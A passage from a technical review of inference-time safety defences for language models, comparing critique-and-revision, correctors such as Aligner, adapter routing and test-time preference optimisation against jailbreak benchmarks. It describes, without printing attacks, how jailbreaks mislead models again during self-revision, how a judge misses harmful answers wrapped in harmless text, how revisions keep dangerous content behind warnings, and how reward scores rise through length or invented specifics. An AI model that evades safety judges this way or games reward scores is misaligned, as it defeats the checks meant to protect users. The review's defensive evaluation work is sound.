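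These harm rates are less informative than they look, because the same cost model runs the loop and scores the result, so any harm it misses counts as a success. On a standard test set, the cost model classified about 96% of answers correctly. Zephyr's best rate, 0.1%, amounts to about three answers out of 2,623, so the cost model's errors could easily be larger than the difference between 0.1% and 1.4%.

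However, revision did more than give the model another try. If the system had drawn a second, independent answer whenever the first one failed, at least 55% of Starling's answers ($0.741^2$) would still have failed, compared with 2% after one revision. But a low harm rate is to be expected, since step 4 asks for a refusal. It is harder to tell whether the revised answers were useful.

Kim and colleagues measured helpfulness with a reward model, counting only safe answers. Starling's average score fell from 4.47 without a defence to 4.18 after one round of revision, or to 3.89 with JSON formatting. Zephyr's rose from 5.01 to 5.44, or to 5.09 with JSON formatting. These averages cover different prompts, because the scores without a defence come from drafts that were already safe, while the scores after revision come from harmful drafts that revision made safe. Reward scores are hard to compare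 across prompts, so the averages don't show whether revision made any given answer more or less helpful. Three people also compared answers, but they agreed so little that the researchers considered the results unreliable.

A more serious gap is that every prompt in the study was a jailbreak, so the experiment doesn't measure performance on ordinary prompts. When the cost model wrongly flags a harmless answer, the loop treats the answer as flawed and prompts the language model to begin with a refusal, so the user could easily lose a good answer.

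### Rewriting the instruction that steers the critique

Kim and colleagues wrote their instructions once and kept them. In MetaSC, Gallego has a second model, the meta-critic, rewrite the safety instruction after each request. If $g_t$ is the instruction in use at request $t$, and $m$ is the meta-critic, then

$$c_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_t, y_t, g_t), \qquad y'_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_t, y_t, c_t, g_t)$$

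$$g_{t+1} \sim m(\cdot \mid x_t, y_t, c_t, y'_t, g_t)$$

The last line is the update rule. The meta-critic reads the whole exchange and writes a new one-sentence instruction for the next request. Its prompt always describes the last critique and revision as insufficient, however good they were. The rule uses no outside score, so the new instruction is not guaranteed to be better than the old one.

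In the jailbreak test, the instruction began as "safety and harmless". With the largest policy model, the first update expanded this into a sentence about protecting people from harm and discouraging illegal or unethical acts, and later updates mostly rephrased that sentence.

Gallego used 52 test attacks, each a harmful request inside a role-play template, and had the guard model Llama Guard 3 label each final answer as safe or unsafe. This is a better setup than in *Break the Breakout* because the judge was not used to produce the answers. The table gives the share of answers labelled safe. The first column of results is for a standing instruction to avoid harmful content, and the second is for critique and revision with fixed prompts.

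| Policy model | System prompt | Fixed self-critique | MetaSC, updates stop after 10 requests | MetaSC, updates continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3, 405B | 81% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Hermes 3, 8B | 38% | 52% | 67% | 81% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 4% | 76% | 83% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 4% | 35% | 86% | 88% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 33% | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 12% | 93% | 98% | 98% |

The gain for Mistral 7B is large. MetaSC's advantage is only one to three answers out of 52 where the fixed self-critique already scored above 90%. Stopping the updates after ten requests made little difference except for the smaller Hermes, so most of the benefit may come from having a specific instruction instead of a vague one. An operator could write such an instruction once by hand. The comparison also favours MetaSC because gpt-4o-mini, a more capable model than several of those tested, wrote its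 instructions. Mistral 7B's score ranged from 83% to 95% depending on the meta-critic.

The instruction can also drift. For Mistral-Nemo, the first update produced a sentence about personal information and cybersecurity awareness, and the instruction was still about those topics at step ten. The safety score still improved, perhaps because almost any longer instruction makes the model more cautious. In a real service, this drift would let one user's requests affect how the system criticises its answers to other users.

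Gallego did not measure helpfulness on ordinary requests. Llama Guard 3 counts a refusal as safe, so a good revision and an unhelpful one can get the same jailbreak score. A second experiment, on 80 cases from the BiGGen benchmark, gives some reassurance. The cases covered eight kinds of safety task, and a judge rated the answers from 1 to 5. MetaSC averaged 4.46, against 4.26 for the fixed self-critique. On honesty about obscure facts, where a blanket refusal shouldn't score well, its rating rose from 4.17 to 4.50. But all eight tasks concern safety. MetaSC also doesn't check whether an answer needs revising, so it would criticise and rewrite even the answer to a question about cooking.

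### How revisions go wrong

A revision can fail by leaving harmful content in the answer. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested for this failure in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first removed most of each model's tendency to refuse by suppressing one pattern in its internal activity. Each model then drafted, criticised and rewrote its answers to 90 harmful requests.

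The two models based on Llama improved the most. One of them, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, removed all the harmful content in several categories. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved less, mainly because their critiques often failed to identify the harm. Llama 3.1 often identified the harm, but then added warnings and kept the dangerous content. Some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer, so a revision could be more dangerous than the draft.

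The warnings are a particular problem for a system that checks revisions automatically. When Eiras and colleagues surrounded harmful answers with harmless text, the judge WildGuard missed all of them. A revision that keeps the draft's instructions and adds warnings before and after them looks rather similar, so it might pass a judge that would have caught the draft.

All four models kept fairly high scores on multiple-choice questions about safety, so a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain why they failed to notice harm. After the researchers had removed its refusals, Qwen2.5 almost always answered "no" when asked directly whether a situation was wrong. A good score on a safety quiz is therefore weak evidence that a model will write useful critiques. These altered models are an extreme case, and the failure rates would probably be different in models with their safety training intact.

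Another failure is to replace the answer with a refusal when the model could have improved it. Refusing is fine if the user wants a bomb recipe, but a poor response to a parent who asks how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous. The wording of the instructions matters. Chacón Menke and Phan asked for a refusal only "if necessary", and found that this phrase helped stop the models from changing harmless answers. Bai and colleagues asked for the removal of harmful content and rarely got evasive revisions.

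A revision can also make a good answer worse without turning it into a refusal, by introducing an error or dropping a detail. Tests that contain only jailbreak prompts can't reveal such damage. It is easiest to measure in mathematics, where the right answer is known.

### Accepting a revision only if it passes a test

Xia (2026), in *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning*, treats each revision as a proposal that the system may reject. Let $F$ be the number of wrong answers that a repair policy $\rho$ corrects, and $B$ the number of correct answers that it breaks. The aim is to

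$$\text{maximise } F(\rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad B(\rho) \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the number of broken answers that the operator will tolerate. By default, the system keeps the original answer. Simple rules first look for warning signs, such as faulty arithmetic or a number in the question that the solution never uses. If they find any, a stronger model writes up to three revisions. The system accepts the first one that passes further checks, including a requirement that the working contain an explicit derivation of the final number.

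Xia tested this on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. The first model, deepseek-v4-flash, had answered all but 58 correctly. The stronger model was deepseek-v4-pro.

| Method | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers broken | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every original answer | 0 | 0 | 95.60% |
| Solve every problem again | 13 | 47 | 93.03% |
| Solve only the flagged problems again | 13 | 7 | 96.06% |
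| Three new solutions to each flagged problem, with checks | 12 | 3 | 96.29% |
| Guarded repair without the derivation check | 15 | 2 | 96.59% |
| Guarded repair | 17 | 0 | 96.89% |

The third row shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of a repair system. Solving the flagged problems again raised accuracy by about half a percentage point, but it also made seven correct answers wrong. The gate made the biggest difference, reducing the number of broken answers from 47 to 7.

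The result in the last row was partly luck. When Xia repeated the repair stage three times on the same original answers, the system made zero, one and two correct answers wrong, and fixed between 12 and 19 wrong ones. On samples of 1,000 problems from another test set, where a much weaker model had written the original answers, it made between zero and six correct answers wrong. The checks also rejected some good revisions. On GSM8K, the stronger model correctly solved 25 of the 58 problems that the first model had got wrong, but the system accepted only 17 of those 25 answers.

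The same accounting applies to safety. In the earlier example of 100,000 answers, the judge catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 1,998 others. If the system revises only the flagged answers, and revision makes 90% of harmful answers safe but spoils 10% of harmless ones, it will fix about 86 answers and break about 200. Revising every answer would fix 90 and break 9,990. A further check that rejected three quarters of the spoiled revisions and restored the drafts would reduce the broken answers from 200 to about 50.

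That last step is harder in safety than in mathematics. When a revised solution fails its checks, Xia's system can return the original, which was probably right. A safety system that did the same could release a draft that its judge had just flagged as harmful. It would need to block the answer instead, unless it had good evidence that the flag was a mistake. The checks are also weaker, because a rule can verify that $276 / 12 = 23$, but only another fallible judge can assess whether a revised answer is safe and still useful.

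One response is to revise only the uncertain cases. In *SafeBehavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model first summarises what the user wants and stops if the aim is clearly harmful. Otherwise it drafts an answer, examines it and produces a confidence score. Depending on the score, the system returns the draft unchanged, refuses, or has the model rewrite the draft to keep what the user needs and remove the risk. The system therefore doesn't revise answers that are clearly harmless or harmful throughout. The method depends on accurate confidence scores, but a prompt that misled the model into writing a harmful draft may also mislead it when it examines that draft.

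### Marking the harmful passages first

Another way to limit the damage is to tell the model which parts of the text need to change. *AEGIS* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this with toxic social media posts and comments in English, Mandarin Chinese and Korean. A separately trained detector marks the offensive passages, labels each as mild or severe, and identifies any group that the text targets. A small language model uses these notes to rewrite the text. The system then scores the new version for toxicity and for how close its meaning is to the original. If either score misses its threshold, the model criticises its output and tries again, up to three times.

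In one comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the rewrites from 1 to 5. Without marked passages, the rewrites scored 1.87 for preserving the original meaning. Marking the passages raised this to 3.00, and adding the rounds of self-criticism raised it to 3.19. The effect of marking on toxicity is less clear. An automatic toxicity score fell from 0.84 to 0.35, but Gemini rated the marked rewrites slightly worse at removing toxicity, at 4.00 compared with 4.37. The automatic score may be biased because it relied partly on the same detector that had marked the passages. With self-criticism added, both measures were better than for the unmarked version. Park and colleagues call the work exploratory and found that the effect of marking varied with the language and the model.

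Their examples show how hard it is to remove harm while keeping the meaning. An insult with a swear word became "You're being really thoughtless!", which makes roughly the same complaint politely. But a Chinese sentence calling disabled people a burden to society became one calling them part of society, which is not what the writer claimed.

AEGIS edits text written by people, and a chatbot's answers raise a somewhat different problem. Marking would suit an answer that is mostly fine, such as advice about paracetamol in which only one number needs more context. In instructions for making a weapon, however, the harm lies in the meaning, so a rewrite that stays close to the original will stay harmful. A test for preserved meaning can therefore catch damage to harmless drafts, but it would give high scores to revisions that keep the meaning of a draft that is harmful throughout.

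## What does a separately trained correction model add?

Critique and revision relies on the policy model to find the faults in its own answer, which small models often do badly. A *corrector* is a separate model trained to turn a flawed answer into a better one. It can be much smaller than the policy model, and the same corrector can be used with several policy models. The best-known example is Aligner, which Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed at Peking University.

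### How Aligner learns to correct

The researchers gathered about 27,000 questions from public datasets and had open models such as Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 answer them. GPT-4, human annotators and Llama-2-70B-Chat then revised the answers. GPT-4 revised the largest share, about 43%, with instructions to remove harmful content in as few changes as possible and to leave harmless answers alone. The human annotators first wrote a harmless version of each answer and then one that was also helpful. This produced about 50,000 examples, each with a question $x$, an original answer $y_o$ and a corrected answer $y_c$.

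The corrector $\mu_\phi$ learns to predict the correction from the other two. Training adjusts its weights $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples. The loss is low when the corrector gives the reference corrections a high probability. This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that the input contains a draft as well as a question.

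The policy model's weights play no part in the training. To see why, consider the probability that the whole system, policy model plus corrector, produces $y_c$. That probability is a sum over every draft the policy model might write, so it is at least as large as the term for the one draft in the dataset:

$$\pi'(y_c \mid x) = \sum_{y} \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y, x)\,\pi(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\,\pi(y_o \mid x)$$

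Taking negative logarithms gives

$$-\log \pi'(y_c \mid x) \le -\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x) - \log \pi(y_o \mid x)$$

The last term does not depend on $\phi$, so training the corrector lowers an upper bound on the whole system's loss, even if the policy model is available only through a paid service.

Aligner first learns to copy the original answer, and then learns to correct it. A correction usually shares a lot of text with the original, so a model that can already copy only has to learn the differences. This warm-up improved the results and worked best with 10,000 to 50,000 copying examples.

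Ji and colleagues claim that correcting an answer is easier to learn than writing one. This is plausible when the correction is mostly deletion. A model that removes a dangerous step from a chemistry answer has to recognise the step, but it can copy the rest without understanding it. The claim is less plausible when the correction needs a fact that the draft lacks. The closest thing to a direct test compared the original Alpaca 7B plus a corrector with a version of Alpaca 7B fine-tuned on the corrector's training data. The corrected answers were clearly more helpful than the fine-tuned model's but almost equal on harmlessness. The system with the corrector also used two models, while the fine-tuned system used one.

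### What the reported gains mean

To measure the gains, GPT-4 compared each corrected answer with its original, and human annotators checked the verdicts. The score is a net win rate:

$$\omega = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{wins} + \text{losses} + \text{ties}} \times 100\%$$

A harmlessness score of +27% could therefore mean 45 wins, 18 losses and 37 ties in 100 comparisons. It does not mean that the harm rate fell by 27%. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter corrector on two sets of 700 prompts, most of which are meant to elicit harmful responses.

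| Policy model | Helpfulness, BeaverTails | Helpfulness, HarmfulQA | Harmlessness, BeaverTails | Harmlessness, HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +18.6% | +16.3% | +25.8% | +28.0% |
| Claude 2 | +58.4% | +69.4% | +30.3% | +42.1% |
| Alpaca 7B | +34.9% | +38.2% | +47.0% | +70.7% |
| Vicuna 33B | +51.0% | −1.0% | +55.9% | +33.6% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | +5.2% | −6.6% | +2.4% | +4.1% |
| Average of 11 models | +27.6% | +16.1% | +21.2% | +26.4% |

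Alpaca, which had no safety training, gained the most in harmlessness on HarmfulQA, while Llama-2-70B-Chat, which had extensive safety training, gained little on either safety set. The average helpfulness gain on the two safety sets was 21.9%. The 68.9% average in the paper's abstract comes from emotional conversations and dialogue summaries.

Claude 2 probably gained so much in helpfulness because its refusals were short, since correction more than tripled the average length of its answers. A longer refusal can be rated more helpful without giving the user much more. When someone asked for legitimate brothels in Tokyo, GPT-4 refused in one sentence. Aligner's version also refused, but added an irrelevant remark about minors and suggested meeting people at local events.

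GPT-4 is not an independent judge because it wrote many of the corrections that Aligner learned from. Its judging instructions also discouraged ties. But a double-blind human evaluation of the smallest corrector gave similar scores, such as +62.2% for Alpaca's harmlessness compared with +65.3% from GPT-4, so the judge's bias probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

The size of the corrector made little difference to harmlessness. Averaged over both safety sets, the gain was about 21.6% with 2 billion parameters, 23.8% with 7 billion and 26.0% with 13 billion. *A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models* (2025) used an even smaller corrector, the older text-rewriting model BART, to correct the outputs of larger models including GPT-4. It reports lower scores for toxicity and jailbreaking, but vague answers would lower those scores too.

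An operator can also use the corrections as training data to avoid running a second model. When Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on answers from their 13-billion-parameter corrector, the larger model's harmlessness rose by 61.6% and its helpfulness by 8.2%. With Alpaca 7B, two preference-based training methods gave similar safety gains but cut helpfulness by 39% and 51%, because the models became too cautious.

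### Correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner has to wait for a complete draft, and by then the policy model may have built several paragraphs on a bad first sentence. Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, moved the correction into the writing process:

1. The policy model writes the next sentence, given the question and the text so far.
2. The corrector reads the question, the text so far and the new sentence, and copies or rewrites that sentence.
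3. The system adds the result to the text, and the policy model continues from there.

The loop ends when the corrector returns nothing or the text reaches its maximum length. Each correction also affects what the policy model writes next. If the draft opens by agreeing to a harmful request and the corrector replaces that sentence with a warning, the policy model is more likely to continue cautiously. The policy model still supplies most of the knowledge, so the corrector needs less of its own. The training loss is the same as Aligner's, except that the corrector also reads the text so far and predicts only one sentence.

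The benefit is clearest in mathematics. A corrector with 8 billion parameters raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 11.3 percentage points, and one with 2 billion raised it by 6.1 points in roughly half the time. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the policy model, an 8-billion-parameter corrector added about 3.5 points and one with 70 billion added at most 4.1, a difference of about four answers on 700 test problems.

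The safety results are much less steady. With a 2-billion-parameter corrector, Llama-2-70B-Chat had headline net win rates of +41.2% for helpfulness and +36.0% for harmlessness, both from round 7. In each round, one sentence is drafted and corrected. The harmlessness score was negative in six of the seven earlier rounds measured, meaning the judge more often preferred the uncorrected answer. Helpfulness peaked at +76.1% in round 3 and fell to +9.9% by round 10. Lou and colleagues attribute the swings to unstable evaluation and the later decline in helpfulness to wordiness. An operator would have to fix the number of rounds in advance, so results from the best round overstate what to expect.

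Stream Aligner also reports that this beats Aligner, which it lists at +21.3% and +7.2%. Those two numbers are identical to the ones Ji and colleagues published for their smallest corrector on HarmfulQA. Stream Aligner's test prompts came from elsewhere, so the comparison is probably not like for like.

The improvement in delay is more convincing. Stream Aligner showed its first token in a tenth of the time Aligner took, because it can release the first sentence as soon as the corrector has finished with it. Its time per token was also 20% lower. The drawback is that the corrector must approve each sentence before the rest of the response is written. The operator also needs a policy model that will continue from edited text.

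### A separate corrector for each kind of harm

Both systems need a second model, which takes up memory and has to process the conversation from the beginning. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, instead add seven small adapters to the policy model itself. An adapter changes a weight matrix $W_0$ by adding the product of two much smaller matrices:

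$$W = W_0 + AB$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, which typically contain less than 1% as many parameters as the full model. A special piece of text switches an adapter on, and the adapter affects only the tokens after that text. The system can therefore reuse the policy model's computations for the conversation and the draft.

One adapter, the router, sorts each draft into one of six categories of harm or labels it harmless. A draft labelled harmless goes straight to the user. Otherwise the system switches on the adapter for that category, which writes a correction. This second adapter is instructed to return an empty string if the draft contains no harm, so a false alarm by the router need not change a good answer. The system can then release the original word for word, which is an advantage over Aligner, which has to copy the whole text by generating it again and might change it.

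However, the adapters' training examples probably gave them little practice at returning nothing. Campbell and colleagues took prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe answer from BeaverTails (17,057 training examples), SafeRLHF (22,349) and HarmfulQA (46,549), and used the safe answer as the "correction". Unlike Aligner's corrections, these were not edits of the unsafe answers. In one example, the draft begins to explain how to manipulate someone, and the target is just an offer to help and a question about what the user wants to know. An adapter trained on such pairs may learn to replace answers instead of repairing them.

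The guard model Granite Guardian supplied the harm labels. The router matched them well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and the share of cases caught) above 80% on all three datasets. The next table shows how often two judges, Llama 70B and Mixtral Small 24B, preferred the corrected answer to the original on SafeRLHF. The policy model was Granite 3.3 with 2 billion parameters, and each cell gives Llama 70B's result first.

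| Harm | Router and adapters | Single adapter, no router | Same model, prompted, no adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 99% / 96% | 99% / 97% | 100% / 99% |
| Profanity | 91% / 86% | 100% / 85% | 100% / 88% |
| Sexual content | 76% / 79% | 93% / 83% | 93% / 79% |
| Social bias | 94% / 94% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Unethical behaviour | 93% / 94% | 100% / 99% | 99% / 99% |
| Violence | 95% / 95% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 99% |

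In the last column, prompting the untrained model worked about as well as training an adapter, which weakens the case for the method. The full system did slightly worse than either, probably because the router sometimes chose the wrong category. Sexual content was the weakest category, and on BeaverTails the version with 8 billion parameters won only 49% and 56% of those comparisons. The wins are also easy to get, because the alternative is a harmful answer, which a plain refusal would usually beat. The experiments include no ordinary tasks, so they don't test the abstract's claim that the system preserves task performance. They also include no jailbreaks.

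The main benefit is therefore speed. On a consumer graphics card, the wait for the first token stayed constant over a five-turn conversation, whereas with ordinary adapters it grew with the length of the text. Campbell and colleagues expect responses to be 7 to 20 times faster than with ordinary adapters, but they base this on earlier work rather than their own measurements. The design requires access to the policy model's weights, and it corrects only one kind of harm per answer.

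### Correctors compared with self-revision

A model that revises its own answer has to process the jailbreak that misled it again, and Kim and colleagues found that it sometimes followed it a second time. Aligner also takes the prompt as input, but it should be harder to mislead because its training always presented the prompt as part of a text to edit, and because an attack tuned to one model may not work on another. Ji and colleagues did not test this, since their safety prompts mostly asked for harmful content directly. The adapter design loses part of this advantage because it reuses the policy model's processing of the jailbreak. A weak corrector can also fail without being misled, for example by copying an answer written in a cipher it can't decode.

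Self-revision has the advantage in knowledge when the policy model is strong. Ji and colleagues compared Aligner with two ways of prompting a model to revise its own answers, one using the instructions from Constitutional AI. Each table cell gives the net win rate for helpfulness, then harmlessness.

| Policy model | Constitutional AI prompts | Self-critique | Aligner, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +20.0% / +9.7% | +26.6% / +15.3% | +17.5% / +26.9% |
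| Alpaca2 7B | +20.0% / +24.1% | +30.1% / +14.4% | +36.6% / +58.9% |
| Beaver 7B | +5.0% / +7.7% | +12.8% / −11.6% | +15.4% / +9.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | −0.5% / +27.4% | +15.0% / +11.1% | +17.8% / +19.5% |

The paper describes Aligner as better on both measures, but GPT-4 improved its own helpfulness more than Aligner did. This would be expected if a small corrector can detect harm but adds little to a strong model's knowledge. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, all three sizes of Aligner made GPT-4 very slightly less reliable, which fits the distortions Xu and colleagues saw. For the question about paracetamol, a corrector without knowledge of the dangerous dose can safely copy the number but can't check whether it is correct, and may introduce an error if it rewrites the sentence.

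Copying the original answer is also the main protection on unfamiliar inputs. Ji and colleagues tested Aligner on programming, general knowledge and mathematics, which its training did not target, and average scores rose slightly for every policy model. They suggest that Aligner tends to copy when a question is unfamiliar. These averages don't show how many correct answers Aligner made wrong, which was the figure that mattered in Xia's repair experiments. Copying is also dangerous when the unfamiliar input is a new kind of harm, because the corrector would pass it on unchanged. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that small correctors struggle with very difficult inputs outside their training data.

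An operator using self-revision can respond to a new kind of harm by editing an instruction. A corrector usually needs new examples and more training, although in the modular framework this means training one more adapter and retraining the router. Ji and colleagues tried adding instructions to a trained Aligner. With GPT-4 as the policy model, asking for more helpfulness gave a net gain of 21.7% over Aligner without the instruction, but asking for more harmlessness gave only 0.2%.

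## How does test-time preference optimisation work?

*Test-time preference optimisation* (TPO) works on several drafts at a time, unlike critique and revision or a corrector, which work on one. The policy model writes a batch of answers, a reward model scores them, and the policy model uses the contrast between the best and the worst to write a new batch. It is called "test-time" because all the work happens after a request arrives. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed TPO in *Test-Time Preference Optimization* as an alternative to training a model on human preferences. They did not design it as a jailbreak defence, but their tests included two safety benchmarks, and TPO can target any quality that a reward model measures.

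### The algorithm

An operator chooses the *width* $N$, the number of answers the policy model samples per round, and the *depth* $D$, the number of revision rounds after the first batch.

1. The policy model writes $N$ answers to the prompt $x$.
2. The reward model $r$ scores each answer, and the system stores the answers and their scores in a cache.
3. The system picks the highest-scoring answer in the cache, $v^+$, and the lowest-scoring one, $v^-$.
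4. The policy model reads the prompt and both answers, and explains what makes one better than the other. Li and colleagues call this explanation the *textual loss*, $\ell$.
5. The policy model turns the explanation into instructions for improving $v^+$. These are the *textual gradient*, $g$.
6. The policy model follows the instructions and writes $N$ new answers.
7. The reward model scores the new answers, and the system adds them to the cache. Steps 3 to 7 run $D$ times in total.
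8. The system returns the highest-scoring answer in the whole cache, whichever round it came from.

Steps 4 to 6 are three kinds of draw from the same policy model $\pi$:

$$\ell \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, v^+, v^-), \qquad g \sim \pi(\cdot \mid v^+, \ell), \qquad v_1, \dots, v_N \sim \pi(\cdot \mid v^+, g)$$

The policy model never receives the scores. In step 4, it is given the user's question and the two answers, labelled "chosen" and "rejected", with an instruction to describe the strengths and weaknesses of each. Its explanation is therefore a guess at why the reward model ranked the answers as it did. If the reward model preferred an answer for a poor reason, such as its length, the policy model will probably give a more plausible reason instead.

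Because TPO keeps every answer in the cache, the best score there can't fall from one round to the next, and the final answer scores at least as high as the best of the first $N$ drafts. This guarantee applies only to the score, which can keep rising after the answers' actual quality has stopped improving.

### A worked example

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "What are some of the best universities for studying robotics?" The policy model writes four answers, and the reward model gives them these scores:

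| Answer | Score | Role in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | −6.5 | Rejected |
| $v_2$ | −5.2 | Not used |
| $v_3$ | −0.3 | Chosen |
| $v_4$ | −3.5 | Not used |

Only the differences between scores matter, so the negative signs can be ignored. The preference formula for reward models predicts that people would prefer $v_3$ to $v_1$ about 99.8% of the time, given the gap of 6.2 between their scores ($\sigma(6.2)$), and $v_3$ to $v_4$ about 96% of the time.

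In the textual loss, the policy model writes that the chosen answer is more comprehensive because it lists five universities, while the rejected one mentions only MIT and gives less detail. The textual gradient suggests naming particular programmes, professors or facilities, and covering student life, job placement rates and links with industry. The policy model then uses these suggestions to write new answers, one of which is a numbered list of at least eight universities.

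The advice is sensible, but most of it is to add material. In another example, a user asks how to get water in the desert. The best first draft already covers five methods, and the suggestions in the textual gradient are to add case studies, limitations, extra tips and references. The final answer adds the wells of the Bedouin and fog harvesting in the Atacama Desert, but it also recommends water-efficient appliances, which would not help a stranded traveller.

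When a third user asks about AI tools for 2D animation, the textual gradient contains a suggestion to add prices, and the final answer gives them, including \$25 a month for one program. The policy model had no price list to consult, so it must have produced these figures from memory, and the reward model couldn't check them. A round of TPO can therefore raise an answer's score by adding specific claims that are wrong.

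### Why the "gradient" is only an analogy

In ordinary training, a gradient is a list of numbers that shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss, a measure of error. The training software moves every weight a little way in the direction that reduces it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\alpha$ is the step size. TPO uses text instead of numbers, so its "loss" is a paragraph of criticism, its "gradient" is a list of suggestions, and its "update" is a request to rewrite. As in critique and revision, the weights stay fixed and only the text the model reads changes. Li and colleagues describe this text as a parameter $\varphi$, so that the model samples from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, \varphi)$ instead of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The next user's request starts again from the original model.

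*∇-Reasoner* (2026) uses real gradients at test time. It computes how changing the numerical scores behind each token of a draft would affect the reward and the fluency of the text, then adjusts the scores in several small steps. It then draws a new token and keeps it only if the full answer that follows gets a higher reward. This requires access to the internals of both the policy model and the reward model. TPO needs only their outputs, so it also works with a policy model that an operator can reach only through a paid service.

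If the analogy holds, better feedback should produce better revisions, as a more accurate gradient would. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on a related task in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They used written feedback to improve a system prompt instead of a single answer, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model and three sets of science, logic and arithmetic problems. In some runs, they deliberately put wrong solutions into the feedback. This did not significantly reduce accuracy on new problems in any set, although 30 runs per setting could be too few to detect a small effect. Merging the three steps into one request made no significant difference except on the logic puzzles, where the three-step version did better.

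Melcer and colleagues think the feedback consisted mostly of general advice, such as to reason step by step, and rarely of lessons from particular problems. TPO's suggestions concern one specific answer, so the finding may not fully apply to it. But TPO takes its prompts for steps 5 and 6 from TextGrad, the best-known software for textual gradients, and a suggestion like "add more detail" is also general advice. Researchers could test this directly by swapping the labels on $v^+$ and $v^-$ and checking whether the revisions got worse.

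In a related comparison, Li and colleagues tested TPO against a *revision* baseline, which also improves the best answer in the cache over several rounds but doesn't show the policy model a rejected answer. On a model without preference training, both methods raised the average reward with every round, and TPO scored higher from the second round. On models that already had preference training, revision added little while TPO kept helping. The contrast with a bad answer therefore seems to help, at least with the reward score. The first round brought the largest gain in every case except one small model, so they set $D = 2$ for most of their tests.

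### Counting the work

TPO samples $N$ answers at the start and $N$ more in each of $D$ rounds, for a total of $N(D+1)$, and the reward model scores all of them. In each round, the policy model also writes one explanation and one set of instructions, which adds $2D$ calls. The standard setting of $N = 5$ and $D = 2$ requires 15 answers, 15 scores and 4 calls for explanations or instructions.

The waiting time depends on how many of these steps must run in sequence. The answers in a batch can be generated in parallel, but the explanation depends on the scores, the instructions depend on the explanation, and the new answers depend on the instructions. The user waits for $1 + 3D$ generations in sequence, or seven at the standard setting. The system can't show any text before the end because it selects the final answer only after scoring the last batch.

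Width and depth can partly replace each other. On the HH-RLHF dataset of conversational prompts, Li and colleagues found that raising the width from 5 to 20 improved the reward score until it levelled off, and that a narrow search could match a wider one by running more rounds. Three of their settings reached similar scores. The counts in the table are calculated from the formulas above.

| Setting | Answers sampled | Critiques and instructions | Generations in sequence |
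|---|---|---|---|
| $N = 15$, $D = 2$ | 45 | 4 | 7 |
| $N = 10$, $D = 3$ | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| $N = 5$, $D = 4$ | 25 | 8 | 13 |

Depth reaches a given score with fewer answers. The last row needs little more than half as many as the first, but its users wait for almost twice as many consecutive generations. An operator with spare hardware and impatient users would choose width.

### Results on ordinary tasks

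Li and colleagues tested TPO mainly on three models from 2024. Two of them, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the 22-billion-parameter Mistral-Small-Instruct, had already had preference training, while the third, Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, had learned only from example answers. Each cell gives the score without TPO, then the score with TPO at $N = 5$ and $D = 2$, using the FsfairX reward model. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, and MATH-500 contains 500 mathematics problems.

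| Policy model | AlpacaEval 2, plain | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 34.9 → 48.5 | 36.9 → 39.1 | 59.0 → 69.5 | 66.4 → 71.6 |
| Mistral-Small-Instruct | 38.5 → 60.5 | 45.7 → 53.4 | 53.8 → 72.2 | 57.6 → 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | 16.8 → 40.5 | 27.8 → 33.0 | 44.1 → 69.7 | 61.8 → 71.2 |

Every score rose. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the plain AlpacaEval win rate went up by 13.6 points, but the length-corrected rate went up by only 2.2. Judges tend to favour longer answers, and the correction estimates what the win rate would be without that advantage. Much of the plain gain therefore probably comes from length, as one would expect from the worked examples. The Arena-Hard figures are plain win rates, so the rise from 59.0 to 69.5 may also come partly from length.

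The mathematics result is harder to attribute to answer length, because making an answer longer does not make it correct. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct solved 26 more problems out of 500. But this compares one sampled answer with the best of 15, and picking the best of 15 would probably have helped even without critiques.

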